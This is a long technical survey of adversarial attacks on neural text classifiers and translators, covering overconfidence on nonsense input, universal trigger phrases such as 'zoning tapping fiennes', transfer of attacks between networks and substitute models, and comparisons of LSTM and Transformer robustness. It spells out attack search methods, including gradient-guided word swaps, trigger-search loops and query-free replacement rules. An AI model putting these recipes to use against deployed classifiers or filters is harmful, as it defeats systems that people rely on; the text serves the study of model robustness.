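```

The network has to divide all of its probability among the labels it knows, with no option for "none of these". Its output can indicate uncertainty only by giving the labels nearly equal scores, and ordinary training never trains it to do this for nonsense.

The toy network shows how this goes wrong. Suppose its positive score is 3 times the last state, its negative score is −3 times the last state, and further training doubles the 3 to 6.

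| Text | Last state | Label | Confidence with 3 | Confidence with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull little film | −0.211 | negative | 78.0% | 92.6% |
| Tuesday Tuesday Tuesday | 0.868 | positive | 99.5% | 99.997% |

Training favours the larger number because it lowers the loss on labelled reviews. The loss on a review is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right label, and for "dull little film" it falls from 0.248 to 0.077. The larger number also raises the network's confidence in its label for the nonsense text, but that text isn't in the training data, so the mistake adds nothing to the loss.

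Nguyen and colleagues explain their pictures in a similar way. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label, and the real examples of a label may fill only a small part of its regions. An input can lie deep inside a region, far from any boundary, and still be nothing like the examples. A model that also estimated how likely an input was to occur could lower its confidence in such cases.

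Older text classifiers seem to have had this problem. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested LSTMs, convolutional networks and simpler models alongside Transformers, and found that many of the older models were often worse than chance at telling unfamiliar text from familiar. The toy network would also fail this test if its confidence were used to make the distinction, because it is more confident about "Tuesday Tuesday Tuesday" than about a real review.

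Overtraining doesn't seem to be the main cause. Feng and colleagues applied input reduction to versions of the SQuAD model saved after every round of training, and the early versions gave similar results.

A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by one number, called the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on real texts. This doesn't help much here because the temperature is the same for every input. Dividing the toy network's first set of scores by 2 lowers its confidence to 65.3% for "dull little film" and 93.1% for the nonsense text, so it is still far more confident about the nonsense. When Gupta and colleagues tried this and two other calibration methods on RoBERTa, the model kept its labels on garbled text about as often as before.

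### Training a network to be unsure

Since ordinary training gives a network no reason to doubt nonsense, Feng and colleagues added one. They measured doubt by entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. For two labels it is 0.693 at 50% each and 0.031 at 99.5% and 0.5%. They reduced all the training examples, then trained the models further to maximise this sum:

```
Σ log p(right label | real text)  +  λ × Σ entropy of the output on reduced texts
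```

The first term rewards correct answers on real texts, the second rewards doubt on reduced ones, and λ sets the balance between them. Feng and colleagues then ran input reduction again on the retrained models:

| Task | Words left before | Words left after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

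The retraining barely reduced accuracy, but its effect was modest. The Tesla question clearly improved, now shrinking to "spend Astor money on ?" with 52% confidence instead of to "did". People's score on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, still far below the 80.58 for full questions. On SNLI, the reduced inputs grew by less than one word on average. The pair that had shrunk to "dancing" now shrinks to "two man dancing", which the model labels a contradiction with 71.7% confidence, slightly more than before.

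The results of this training depend on the kind of nonsense used. Feng and colleagues also trained on text shortened to the same lengths by deleting words at random, which gave no improvement. Gupta and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave RoBERTa an extra label, "invalid", and trained it on garbled texts. With all nine kinds of garbling in the training data, it recognised 97% of the garbled entailment pairs. A version trained only on alphabetically sorted text recognised 99% of shuffled texts but 29% of texts with half the words deleted.

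More varied training data may help prevent meaningless text from receiving a confident label. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained detectors on a large auxiliary collection of unrelated data. The detectors also got better at spotting kinds of unfamiliar input that were not in that collection.

A network that rejects all the nonsense inputs it has seen may still fail when someone searches for new ones. Nguyen and colleagues added their evolved pictures to the digit network's training data under a new "fooling" label, retrained it and evolved new pictures. They repeated this until they had 15 networks, and the last one still gave new unrecognisable pictures a median confidence of 99.15%. The same method worked much better on the photograph network, where the median fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

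Di Giovanni and Brambilla had mixed results with text as well when they retrained BERT on the evolved strings. A new search found no string above the threshold on the paraphrase task, but on the grammar task the scores climbed about as fast as they had against the original model.

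## Do failures carry over to other inputs and other networks?

Most attacks run a new search for every text, and the altered text they find may not fool any other network. When a failure carries over, an attacker can prepare the alteration once and reuse it without access to the victim model. A failure that carries over also suggests a cause that the texts or networks share, such as their training data.

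### One phrase for many texts

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for universal triggers. Their objective averages the loss over a whole dataset:

```
choose the trigger a that minimises:   average over texts t of  L(y', f(a; t))
```

Here a; t is the trigger joined to the text, y' is the wrong label the attacker wants, and L is the network's loss for that label.

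The toy network shows the effect of averaging the loss over several texts. Suppose an attacker can add one word to the end of a negative text. "Dull little film" ends at −0.211, so any added word with a value above 0.106 makes the label positive. The same words in reverse order end at −0.650, so the added word needs a value above 0.325. An attack on the first text alone might find a word with a value of 0.2, which would fail on the second. Minimising the average loss over both texts favours a word with a value large enough to work on both.

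The search is a loop:

1. Choose a trigger length, fill the trigger with copies of "the", and put it in front of every text.
2. Run the network on a batch of texts and compute the gradient of the loss for each trigger word, averaged over the batch.
3. Shortlist replacements for each trigger word with HotFlip's swap score, this time looking for swaps that lower the loss.
4. Go through the trigger from left to right, try the shortlisted words and keep those that give the lowest loss on the batch.
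5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles.

Several restarts ended with different triggers and a similar loss, so a network can have many triggers of about the same strength.

Wallace and colleagues attacked a BiLSTM that labels film reviews from SST. They excluded words with obvious sentiment, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review could change the right answer. They also searched on one set of reviews and measured accuracy on another, so the results show that the triggers carry over to new texts:

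| Reviews | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% | 23.6% |

The first trigger flipped about two thirds of the positive reviews that the network had labelled correctly. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%. These are fairly clear errors, because adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to a positive review doesn't make it negative.

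The triggers work at the front of the review, which would be a poor place to attack the toy network. There, "Tuesday dull little film" ends at −0.152, so the label stays negative. A BiLSTM is more vulnerable to a trigger at the front because its right-to-left half reads the trigger last.

### Regularities in the training data

Wallace and colleagues also attacked entailment models trained on SNLI by adding one word to the start of the second sentence. They searched for words using the averaged gradients of two networks, the LSTM-based ESIM and a simpler attention model without recurrent layers. They then tested the words on a third network that the search had not used, a version of the attention model with different embeddings.

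| Right label | Trigger | ESIM before | ESIM after | Unseen network before | Unseen network after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.49% | 0.03% | 90.88% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 89.49% | 0.83% | 90.88% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.62% | 0.53% | 83.04% | 13.61% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 84.62% | 6.06% | 83.04% | 28.86% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 86.31% | 73.31% | 85.17% | 60.67% |

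The likely cause is how people wrote the data. Crowd workers composed the second sentences of SNLI to fit a given label, and an easy way to contradict a picture of people doing something is to write that nobody is doing it. A network can therefore learn that "nobody" signals a contradiction without comparing the two sentences. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how closely a word and a label go together:

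```
PMI(word, label)  =  log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]
```

Suppose a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the pairs containing a certain word are contradictions. The word then occurs with the contradiction label 2.7 times as often as chance predicts, and its PMI with that label is about 1. Of all the words in SNLI, "nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction.

Wallace and colleagues then tested the explanation by choosing words for their high PMI instead of searching for them. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the second sentence cut the attention model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1% and 4%. These triggers exploit statistics the network learned, whereas some attacks on Mamba overwrite what the model has stored about the text.

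The near-zero accuracies overstate how badly the networks fail, because the added word can change the correct label. "Nobody" is a negation, so a reader might well agree that "nobody a man is outside" contradicts a sentence about a man outside. Even "championship" adds something the first sentence doesn't establish, which arguably makes the pair neutral. Only the contradiction pairs are fairly safe from such label changes, and accuracy on them fell much less.

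Wallace and colleagues suspect that the triggers had less effect on contradictions because networks tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't be tailored to repeat words from each first sentence.

Word statistics explain less about the triggers for question answering. These were tested on BiDAF, a network with LSTM layers that marks the answer to a question in a passage. BiDAF answered "new york" to 42.9% of "where" questions when the words "; into where : new york where people where where" were placed in front of the passage. Triggers assembled from words with high PMI did barely better than inserting the answer alone. When Wallace and colleagues cut each "where" question down to the word "where", the success rate rose to 100%. BiDAF seems to have largely picked out text that resembled a place, and the trigger contained a conspicuous example.

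### Triggers that read more like English

Readers will notice "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a review, and a simple filter could detect it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the three words occur an average of 14 times in the SST data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews.

Song and colleagues made triggers with a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search changed the numbers instead of the words, in the direction that raised the victim's loss. It stayed within a fixed distance of its starting point, because numbers farther away tend to produce garbled text. They ran the search from 256 starting points and chose the trigger with the best balance of damage and fluency, using GPT-2 to measure fluency.

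The victim was a two-layer LSTM trained on SST. The table compares eight-word triggers from the two methods:

| Reviews | Accuracy without trigger | With natural trigger | With Wallace and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.00% | 26.95% | 15.51% |
| Negative | 82.57% | 8.55% | 2.85% |

The natural trigger for negative reviews, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", is ungrammatical but looks less strange than the older triggers. People judged 44% of the texts with natural triggers to be naturally written, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered texts. The natural triggers are somewhat less effective than the older ones.

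These triggers also came at the start of the review. If this LSTM read only from left to right, as the description suggests, its gates must have carried the trigger's effect through the rest of the review. SST reviews are about 17 words long on average. The ability to retain information from early words, which the toy network lacks, also preserves the effect of an early trigger.

On SNLI, eight-word triggers did overcome ESIM's resistance on contradiction pairs, cutting accuracy from 79.83% to 26.78% with a natural trigger and to 23.02% with the older method. But longer triggers also make it less clear whether the original label is still correct. One natural trigger for neutral pairs, "the man drowned in hospital and died in", adds a new event to the second sentence.

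This problem is worse in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which kept Wallace and colleagues' search but accepted only certain sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and penalised phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. One trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and the best trigger cut accuracy on positive SST reviews from 91% to 4%. A review that opens with those words and then praises the film is at best mixed, so "negative" is a defensible label.

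In comparison tests by Arockiaraj and colleagues, the hand-written trigger "bad bad bad" cut accuracy to 38%, and the best of some randomly sampled triggers, "pointless sooooo lifeless", cut it to 11%. In a test on SNLI, putting the hand-picked word "spaghetti" in front of the second sentence reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 20%. Here too, low accuracy doesn't require a clever search or reveal much about the network, because the triggers weren't filtered for sentiment and almost any added word can spoil an entailment pair. The paper also never names the network attacked, so its results can't count as evidence about recurrent networks in particular.

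### Why a second network might make the same mistake

Networks trained on the same data learn many of the same regularities, including accidental ones. If "routine" occurs mostly in negative film reviews and its synonym "everyday" mostly in positive ones, replacing "routine" with "everyday" will push any network that has learned this pattern towards "positive". Shared embeddings add to the effect, because networks that use the same embedding table start with the same measure of which words are similar.

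In one example from *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured how much each word in a headline beginning "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings" mattered to a range of networks. Most of the networks relied on the same three words, "Storage", "servers" and "HP", and most reacted more strongly to "depot" than to other replacements for "Storage".

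But two networks seldom have exactly the same boundary between labels, and a search that stops at the first error leaves the text barely past the first network's boundary. Suppose an attacker replaces "film" in "dull little film" with a word whose value is 0.12. The toy network's final state becomes 0.006, barely positive. A second toy network that keeps 0.6 of its old state at each step instead of 0.5 ends at −0.054, so the attack doesn't transfer. A word with a value of 0.2 would make both networks misclassify the text. An attack is therefore more likely to transfer if it moves the text well past the first network's boundary.

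An attacker who can query the victim network can also train a substitute to imitate it. Hu and Tan (2017) did this with recurrent networks that classify sequences of program calls. They trained a recurrent substitute to approximate a victim whose structure and weights they treated as unknown, then used the substitute to develop altered sequences. The victim misclassified most of them. This setting favours the attacker more than ordinary transfer does, because the substitute learns from the victim's behaviour.

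### Reading a transfer table

Transfer results are easy to misread because studies report them in different ways. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the results for Yelp reviews look like this:

| Texts altered to fool | Accuracy of BERT | Accuracy of the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 56.7% | 0.0% |

The figures are accuracies, so lower numbers mean more transfer. The LSTM was wrong on 47.5% of the texts made to fool BERT, and BERT was wrong on 43.3% of those made to fool the LSTM. The zeros show that the table includes only texts that fooled the network they were made for, which can make the transfer rate much higher. If an attack fools the first network on 50 of 100 texts, and 20 of those also fool the second, the transfer rate is 40% of the successful texts but 20% of all texts.

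A transfer rate also includes mistakes that the second network would have made anyway. The same study tested MNLI, another collection of entailment pairs, and BERT mislabeled 27.4% of the texts made for ESIM. But BERT also mislabels 15.7% of unaltered MNLI pairs. The fair baseline is probably somewhat lower, since pairs that ESIM labels correctly should be easier than average. Even so, a good part of the 27.4% may not be due to the attack.

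The next table gives error rates instead of accuracies. The swarm results come from Zang and colleagues, who used sememes. The local-search results come from Liu and colleagues' 2021 study, which used the same candidate words. The recurrent network is a BiLSTM in both studies. The last two rows repeat the Yelp and MNLI results.

| Attack | Texts | Made for the recurrent network: BERT's errors | Made for BERT: recurrent network's errors |
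|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | IMDB | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Swarm | SST-2 | 35.3% | 41.9% |
| Swarm | SNLI | 40.5% | 53.1% |
| Local search | IMDB | 22.5% | 20.6% |
| Local search | SST-2 | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Local search | SNLI | 41.1% | 50.3% |
| Beam search | Yelp | 43.3% | 47.5% |
| Beam search | MNLI (ESIM) | 27.4% | 34.9% |

In most rows, between a fifth and a half of the texts also fool the second network, far below the success rate of a direct attack. The swarm attack fooled the BiLSTM on every IMDB review, but BERT mislabelled only about a quarter of the resulting texts.

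Liu and colleagues reran the swarm search for comparison and concluded that local search gives better transfer. But the swarm's transfer rates were 2 to 5 points lower in their rerun than in Zang and colleagues' original test. Local search beat the rerun by about the same amount, so the choice of search may not matter much for transfer.

Transfer looks stronger from BERT to the recurrent network than the other way round in every row except those for IMDB. On SST-2, the difference for the swarm is 6.6 points, but the BiLSTM is 6.5 points less accurate than BERT on unaltered sentences, so ordinary errors could explain it. Ordinary errors probably can't explain the 12.6-point difference on SNLI, where the gap in accuracy on unaltered sentences is only about 5 points.

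Some of the transferred "errors" may also be correct answers. Zang and colleagues had people label 200 of the SST-2 sentences that their attack had altered to fool the BiLSTM. These labels matched the original ones for 70.5% of the sentences, compared with 90% for unaltered sentences. An edit that actually makes a negative sentence positive is especially likely to transfer, because a second network that labels the new sentence correctly will appear to have been fooled. None of these studies reports transfer separately for sentences that kept their meaning.

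Researchers usually measure the effect of universal triggers over a whole class of texts. When Song and colleagues tried triggers made for their LSTM on BERT, accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Triggers made for BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points, respectively. Triggers also transferred between two LSTMs of the same design trained on different sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB, with drops of 18 to 34 points. Networks can therefore fail on the same triggers without having the same training texts, although these two sets probably share many regularities because both contain film reviews.

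### A comparison of 63 networks

Yuan and colleagues ran a much larger test to find out what makes texts transfer. They trained 63 classifiers. Most were LSTMs, BiLSTMs and convolutional networks with different depths, embeddings and ways of splitting up the text, and the rest were BERT and two related models. For each network, they attacked 1,000 news items or film reviews and tried 500 of the successful texts on all the other networks. Their transfer rates therefore include only texts that had fooled the network originally attacked.

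These are the average shares of AG News items that fooled the second network. The attack was PWWS, which greedily replaces words with synonyms from WordNet.

| Made for | LSTM | BiLSTM | Convolutional | BERT and relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| Convolutional | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT and relatives | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

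Even between two LSTMs, fewer than half the adversarial texts transferred on average. Transfer doesn't seem to depend heavily on recurrence, because texts made for an LSTM fooled convolutional networks only slightly less often than they fooled BiLSTMs.

To separate the causes, Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of each network that differed only in their random starting weights, and measured transfer between the copies. They then changed one feature of the source network at a time and recorded how far transfer fell below this base rate:

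| What differed | News items | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into words, characters or both | 28.6 points | 28.5 points |
| Architecture | 19.7 points | 14.5 points |
| Embeddings | 8.5 points | 11.4 points |
| Number of layers | 6.6 points | 4.5 points |

How a network splits its text mattered more than whether it was recurrent. Texts made for word-level networks fooled character-level networks only about 22% of the time. The four features ranked in the same order with texts from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm, but the drops were only 1 to 5 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack.

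The headline about storage suggests one reason why splitting matters so much. Yuan and colleagues tried eight replacements for "Storage". Five of them, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", had identical effects on each word-level network. Those five were presumably missing from the vocabulary, so swapping one in effectively deletes "Storage", as DeepWordBug's misspellings do, whereas a network that reads characters still receives the replacement's letters.

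Shared embeddings also made transfer between networks more likely, though less so. Texts made for word-level networks with GloVe, a widely used embedding table, fooled other GloVe networks 50.3% of the time, compared with 38.9% for texts made for networks with randomly initialised embeddings.

### Attacking several networks at once

A text that fools several different networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Wallace and colleagues saw this with their "where" triggers. A trigger made for a single BiDAF network worked on only 5.9% of questions on a version with different embeddings, while a trigger made for two BiDAF networks with different starting weights worked on 30.7%. They then shortened the second trigger to "where new york where where where", choosing which words to remove by querying the new network. This raised the figure to 51.3%, so the longer version had contained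 words that helped only against the original networks, but the queries mean this last gain isn't purely transfer. Using two networks didn't help on a character-based version, where the rate went from 9.4% to 8.4%.

Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to decide which networks to attack together. Each candidate is a set of networks rather than a text, with this fitness:

```
fitness(S) = average over target networks t of:
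                 the highest value, among members s of S other than t, of:
                     the lower of the two attacks' transfer rates from s to t
```

The formula favors sets whose members transfer well to different targets. Suppose network A transfers to two targets at rates of 50% and 20%, B at 30% and 40%, and C at 48% and 22%. The set of A and B scores 45%, the average of its best rates on each target, 50% and 40%. A and C score only 36%, although B and C each average 35%. To make a child, the algorithm merges two sets and draws the required number of networks from them at random. It sometimes also swaps one network for another.

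The sets it found usually mixed recurrent and other networks. Texts made for such a set transferred better than texts made for single networks, and in most cases better than texts made for sets that a senior researcher had chosen. They sometimes transferred better than the average between two copies of the same network. The gains shrank once a set had more than six networks.

Yuan and colleagues then turned a set of six networks into a list of word-replacement rules. They made every allowed swap in the training texts and recorded how far each one moved the set's scores towards the wrong label, on average. To attack a new text, they applied the highest-ranked rules without querying the victim at all. For comparison, they made a second list from PMI alone, with no network involved. The table gives success rates when up to 30% of the words may change:

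| Victim | Texts | Rules from six networks | Rules from PMI | PWWS, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | News | 75.9% | 45.1% | 64.1% |
| LSTMs | Film reviews | 95.3% | 87.3% | 95.2% |
| BERT and relatives | News | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% |
| BERT and relatives | Film reviews | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% |

The PMI column is the best evidence here that shared data causes much of the transfer. On film reviews, simple counts of which words go with which label were enough to change the LSTMs' answers 87.3% of the time. On news, the counts were much less effective than the rules from networks, so there the networks must have shared more than individual word statistics.

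Most of these victim networks belonged to the pool from which the algorithm had chosen its six networks, which may have helped the rules fool them, but the rules did about as well on a network from outside the pool. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the procedure for SNLI, the rules fooled ESIM 72.4% of the time. TextFooler fooled it 72.9% of the time but needed about 25 queries per text.

These rates are much higher than those in the transfer tables, partly because the limits on the attacks are loose. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) limited its attack to changing 10% of the words and making 100 queries, which returned only labels. The attack succeeded against an LSTM on 47.6% of film reviews and 17.3% of news items. Yuan and colleagues allowed three times as many changes, and some of their rules change the meaning as well as the wording. One replaces "excruciating" with "harrowing"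 in negative reviews, which could turn a complaint about a film into praise.

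## Are recurrent networks easier to fool than Transformers?

GAversary did more damage to an LSTM than to BERT, and many other attacks produce a gap in the same direction. Recurrence may not be the cause, because BERT also differs from a typical LSTM classifier in other ways. It was pretrained on a huge amount of unlabelled text before it learned to label reviews, it splits words into pieces, and it has far more weights.

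### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Embeddings alone can decide whether an attack succeeds, even when the recurrent formula stays the same. In the toy network, the label of "dull little film" becomes positive when the last word's value exceeds 0.114. If training on a few reviews happened to give "movie" the value 0.15, replacing "film" with "movie" would flip the label. If training on much more text had instead given "movie" a value of −0.05, close to the −0.1 of "film", the same swap would not change the label.

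| What should be equal | What a difference can do |
|---|---|
| Training texts and pretraining | More text teaches a network which words are interchangeable |
| Embeddings | Synonyms may lie close together in one table and far apart in another |
| Tokens | A misspelling deletes a word for a word-level network but leaves pieces of it for a subword one |
| Accuracy on unaltered texts | A less accurate network may have more texts near its boundary |
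| Permitted edits | An attack may draw its candidate words from each network's own embeddings |
| Search budget and method | A search can fail because it suits one design badly |

Published comparisons control only some of these.

### A pretrained BERT against an LSTM

Jin and colleagues attacked three classifiers with TextFooler under the same rules. The LSTM and the convolutional network both used GloVe embeddings and had no other pretraining. Their accuracies before and after the attack give these success rates:

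| Texts | LSTM | Convolutional | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews | 96.2% | 96.4% | 86.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 99.7% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% |
| AG News | 95.8% | 98.4% | 86.7% |
| Fake news | 82.6% | 83.6% | 80.3% |

BERT was harder to fool on all five collections, and the attack had to change more of the words in each text. But the convolutional network did slightly worse than the LSTM on all of them, so removing recurrence is not enough to make a network robust. BERT's advantage could come from attention, pretraining or both.

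The advantage also nearly disappeared on entailment. Calculated from the accuracies Jin and colleagues report, TextFooler's success rate on SNLI pairs was 94.1% against the LSTM-based ESIM and 95.5% against BERT. On MultiNLI, it was 90.1% against ESIM and 88.7% against BERT.

The size of the gap can also depend on how many words change. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, collected word swaps that had changed a convolutional network's labels on Amazon electronics reviews. One rule replaces "good" with "fantastic" before a noun. They then applied the rules to a two-layer LSTM and to DistilBERT:

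| Words changed | LSTM accuracy | DistilBERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 88.4% |

After one change, the LSTM lost three points and DistilBERT lost one, but after three changes DistilBERT had lost slightly more than the LSTM. Singh, Joshi and colleagues attribute DistilBERT's smaller initial loss to attention, because it builds each word's representation partly from the words around it. Pretraining could explain it equally well. The test also partly measures transfer from a convolutional network, and such transfer tends to be weaker to BERT and its relatives than to LSTMs.

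### Taking the pretraining away

In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining. They trained a BiLSTM with an attention layer, an ordinary BERT, and a small three-layer BERT without pretraining. On Yelp reviews, these reached 90.7%, 93.7% and 87.3% accuracy, respectively. Each attack could replace one word in each of 100 reviews that all three networks had labelled correctly.

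| How the attack chose the word and its replacement | LSTM | BERT | Small BERT, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at random | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Any word, replaced by a listed synonym | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Word with the lowest attention, any replacement | 16% | 11% | 32% |
| Word with the highest attention, any replacement | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| Most influential word, any replacement | 79% | 52% | 53% |
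| Most influential word, replacement that keeps the sentence vector close | 78% | 50% | 53% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that recurrent networks are easier to fool. The small BERT had no pretraining and was less accurate than the LSTM on unaltered reviews, yet it failed much less often. Pretraining made almost no difference in those rows, though it did help against attacks that replaced words with listed synonyms.

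The attention rows are harder to interpret. The LSTM's attention layer weights the hidden states just before the decision, so a high weight directly indicates a word that matters. For the two BERTs, Hsieh and colleagues used the first layer's weights, which are much further from the decision. They describe the self-attentive models as consistently harder to fool, but the small BERT failed twice as often as the LSTM when the attack replaced the word with the lowest attention.

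A bigger problem is that the altered texts were not equally valid. Human raters gave the original label to 68.8% of the reviews altered to fool BERT, but only 52.1% of those altered to fool the LSTM, about what guessing between two labels would give. The attack in the last row measured closeness with sentence vectors, and Hsieh and colleagues think BERT's vectors reflect meaning better. Multiplying the success rates by these shares gives roughly 41% real errors for the LSTM and 34% for BERT, which reduces the gap from 28 points to about six. This estimate is crude, and there are no human ratings for the small BERT.

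On MultiNLI, replacing the most influential word fooled the LSTM 95% of the time and BERT 75% of the time. This gap is much larger than the one TextFooler produced on the same dataset, so the gap depends on the attack and on which LSTM-based model it targets. The small BERT never became accurate enough for this test.

Hsieh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect attention to be more robust. In a simple attention layer, the score between words i and j is:

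```
s_ij  =  x_i · M x_j
```

Here x_i and x_j are the two words' vectors and M is a learned matrix. If an attacker changes word j's vector by Δ, only one score changes for every other word i, by x_i · MΔ. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so this change should be small for most words. If the vectors are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the change's expected size is at most Cδ/√d, where δ is the maximum length of Δ and C depends on the weights. With 768 dimensions and Cδ equal to 1, this bound is 0.036. In a recurrent network, by contrast, changing one word alters every later state.

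The argument suggests robustness but is far from proving it. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, an attacker doesn't pick Δ at random, and the changes spread through the sentence as more layers process it. A change to every later state can also be small. In the toy network, raising "dull" by 0.3 moves the final state by only 0.047. Hsieh and colleagues did measure larger changes in the LSTM, where one successful swap moved the word vectors by an average of 83% of their length, compared with 56% in BERT, but they used the pretrained BERT for this comparison.

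### Translators trained on the same sentences

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, controlled for more of the differences between the models. They trained LSTM and Transformer translators without pretraining on the same sentence pairs, from Czech, German and French into English. They built word-level and subword versions of each, with the same vocabulary settings for both designs. The LSTM had attention between its encoder and decoder, as most LSTM translators did.

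Their attack replaced three words per sentence, using gradients to score candidate replacements much as HotFlip does. Each replacement could be any word, a misspelling made by swapping letters, or one of the original word's ten nearest neighbours in the translator's own embeddings. The table shows what percentage of its quality score, chrF, each translator lost, as a range over the three languages. This score measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one.

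| Tokens | Permitted replacement | LSTM's loss | Transformer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Any word | 25.4–25.6% | 24.7–25.2% |
| Words | Swapped letters | 23.6–24.9% | 21.6–23.2% |
| Words | Near neighbour | 15.0–15.6% | 18.6–20.7% |
| Subwords | Any word | 25.8–27.0% | 24.0–25.3% |
| Subwords | Swapped letters | 18.7–19.8% | 17.0–18.4% |
| Subwords | Near neighbour | 15.0–17.1% | 18.6–19.0% |

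The LSTM did slightly worse with unrestricted swaps and misspellings, but the Transformer did clearly worse with near neighbours. A near neighbour is the smallest change to an embedding that the attack can make, so this result fits poorly with Hsieh and colleagues' theory, which predicts that attention has the advantage when changes are small.

However, the near-neighbour test didn't give both networks the same candidates. A Transformer whose embedding table groups words less well by meaning would face more damaging swaps. For German and French at word level, the altered sentences were about equally close in spelling to the originals for both designs, so larger spelling changes don't explain the Transformer's larger loss. But spelling is a poor guide to meaning, and one neighbour swap turned "pourquoi" ("why") into "interrogez" ("interrogate"). Michel and colleagues don't establish why the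 Transformer lost more.

Their results also show that the choice of tokens can distort a comparison. Swapping letters lowers the word-level LSTM's score by about 6 to 7 points more than the subword Transformer's. Giving the LSTM subwords removes about 4 to 6 of those points, so most of the gap comes from tokenization rather than recurrence.

*Seq2Sick* is often cited as evidence that Transformers are harder to fool than recurrent networks. Cheng and colleagues report that their one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate against a Transformer than against their LSTMs. It succeeded almost every time on the LSTMs, so its success rate on the Transformer was about 83%. The altered inputs were also less similar to the originals, which suggests that the Transformer took more effort to fool. But the Transformer read subwords and the LSTMs read whole words, so the difference may not be due to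 architecture alone. The paper also gives the comparison in a single sentence, without a table.

In Hsieh and colleagues' translation tests, an LSTM was easier to fool than a Transformer. A keyword attack that changed at most three words succeeded on 27.5% of sentences for the LSTM and 10.5% for the Transformer. One typing error per sentence cut the LSTM's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, by 46%, and the Transformer's by 25%. But these tests have a different confounder, because the Transformer was much better to begin with, at 34.9 BLEU to the LSTM's 25.1. Hsieh and colleagues trained the LSTM themselves on 453,000 sentence pairs and downloaded a Transformer that was already trained.

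*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) also links robustness to tokenization. It reports that 18 large language models degrade almost identically under word-level noise but differently under character-level noise, because each tokenizer splits the altered text differently. Two Transformers can also differ considerably in robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a study of filters for fraudulent text messages, heavy character changes gave XLM-RoBERTa a degradation score of 0.23 and mBERT a score of 0.15, although XLM-RoBERTa had performed better on unaltered messages.

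### The ranking can depend on the attack

In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested two LSTM and two Transformer speech recognisers against several attacks that add noise to a recording. All four recognisers were trained on the same 960 hours of speech.

The LSTMs made more errors than the Transformers under projected gradient descent, which looks for the most damaging noise below a fixed loudness. A genetic algorithm raised word error rates by 18 to 20 points for the LSTMs and 15 to 17 for the Transformers.

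The Carlini–Wagner attack reversed the order, with the Transformers easier to fool than the LSTMs. The attack searches for the quietest noise that makes the recogniser output a chosen sentence. It succeeded on every recording against both Transformers, with noise 37 and 40 decibels below the speech, which is close to inaudible. Against the LSTMs it succeeded on 66% and 91% of recordings, with noise only 14 and 23 decibels below the speech. Between recognisers with the same overall layout, the noise had to be roughly 14 times as strong for the LSTM in one pair and 7 times as strong in the other.

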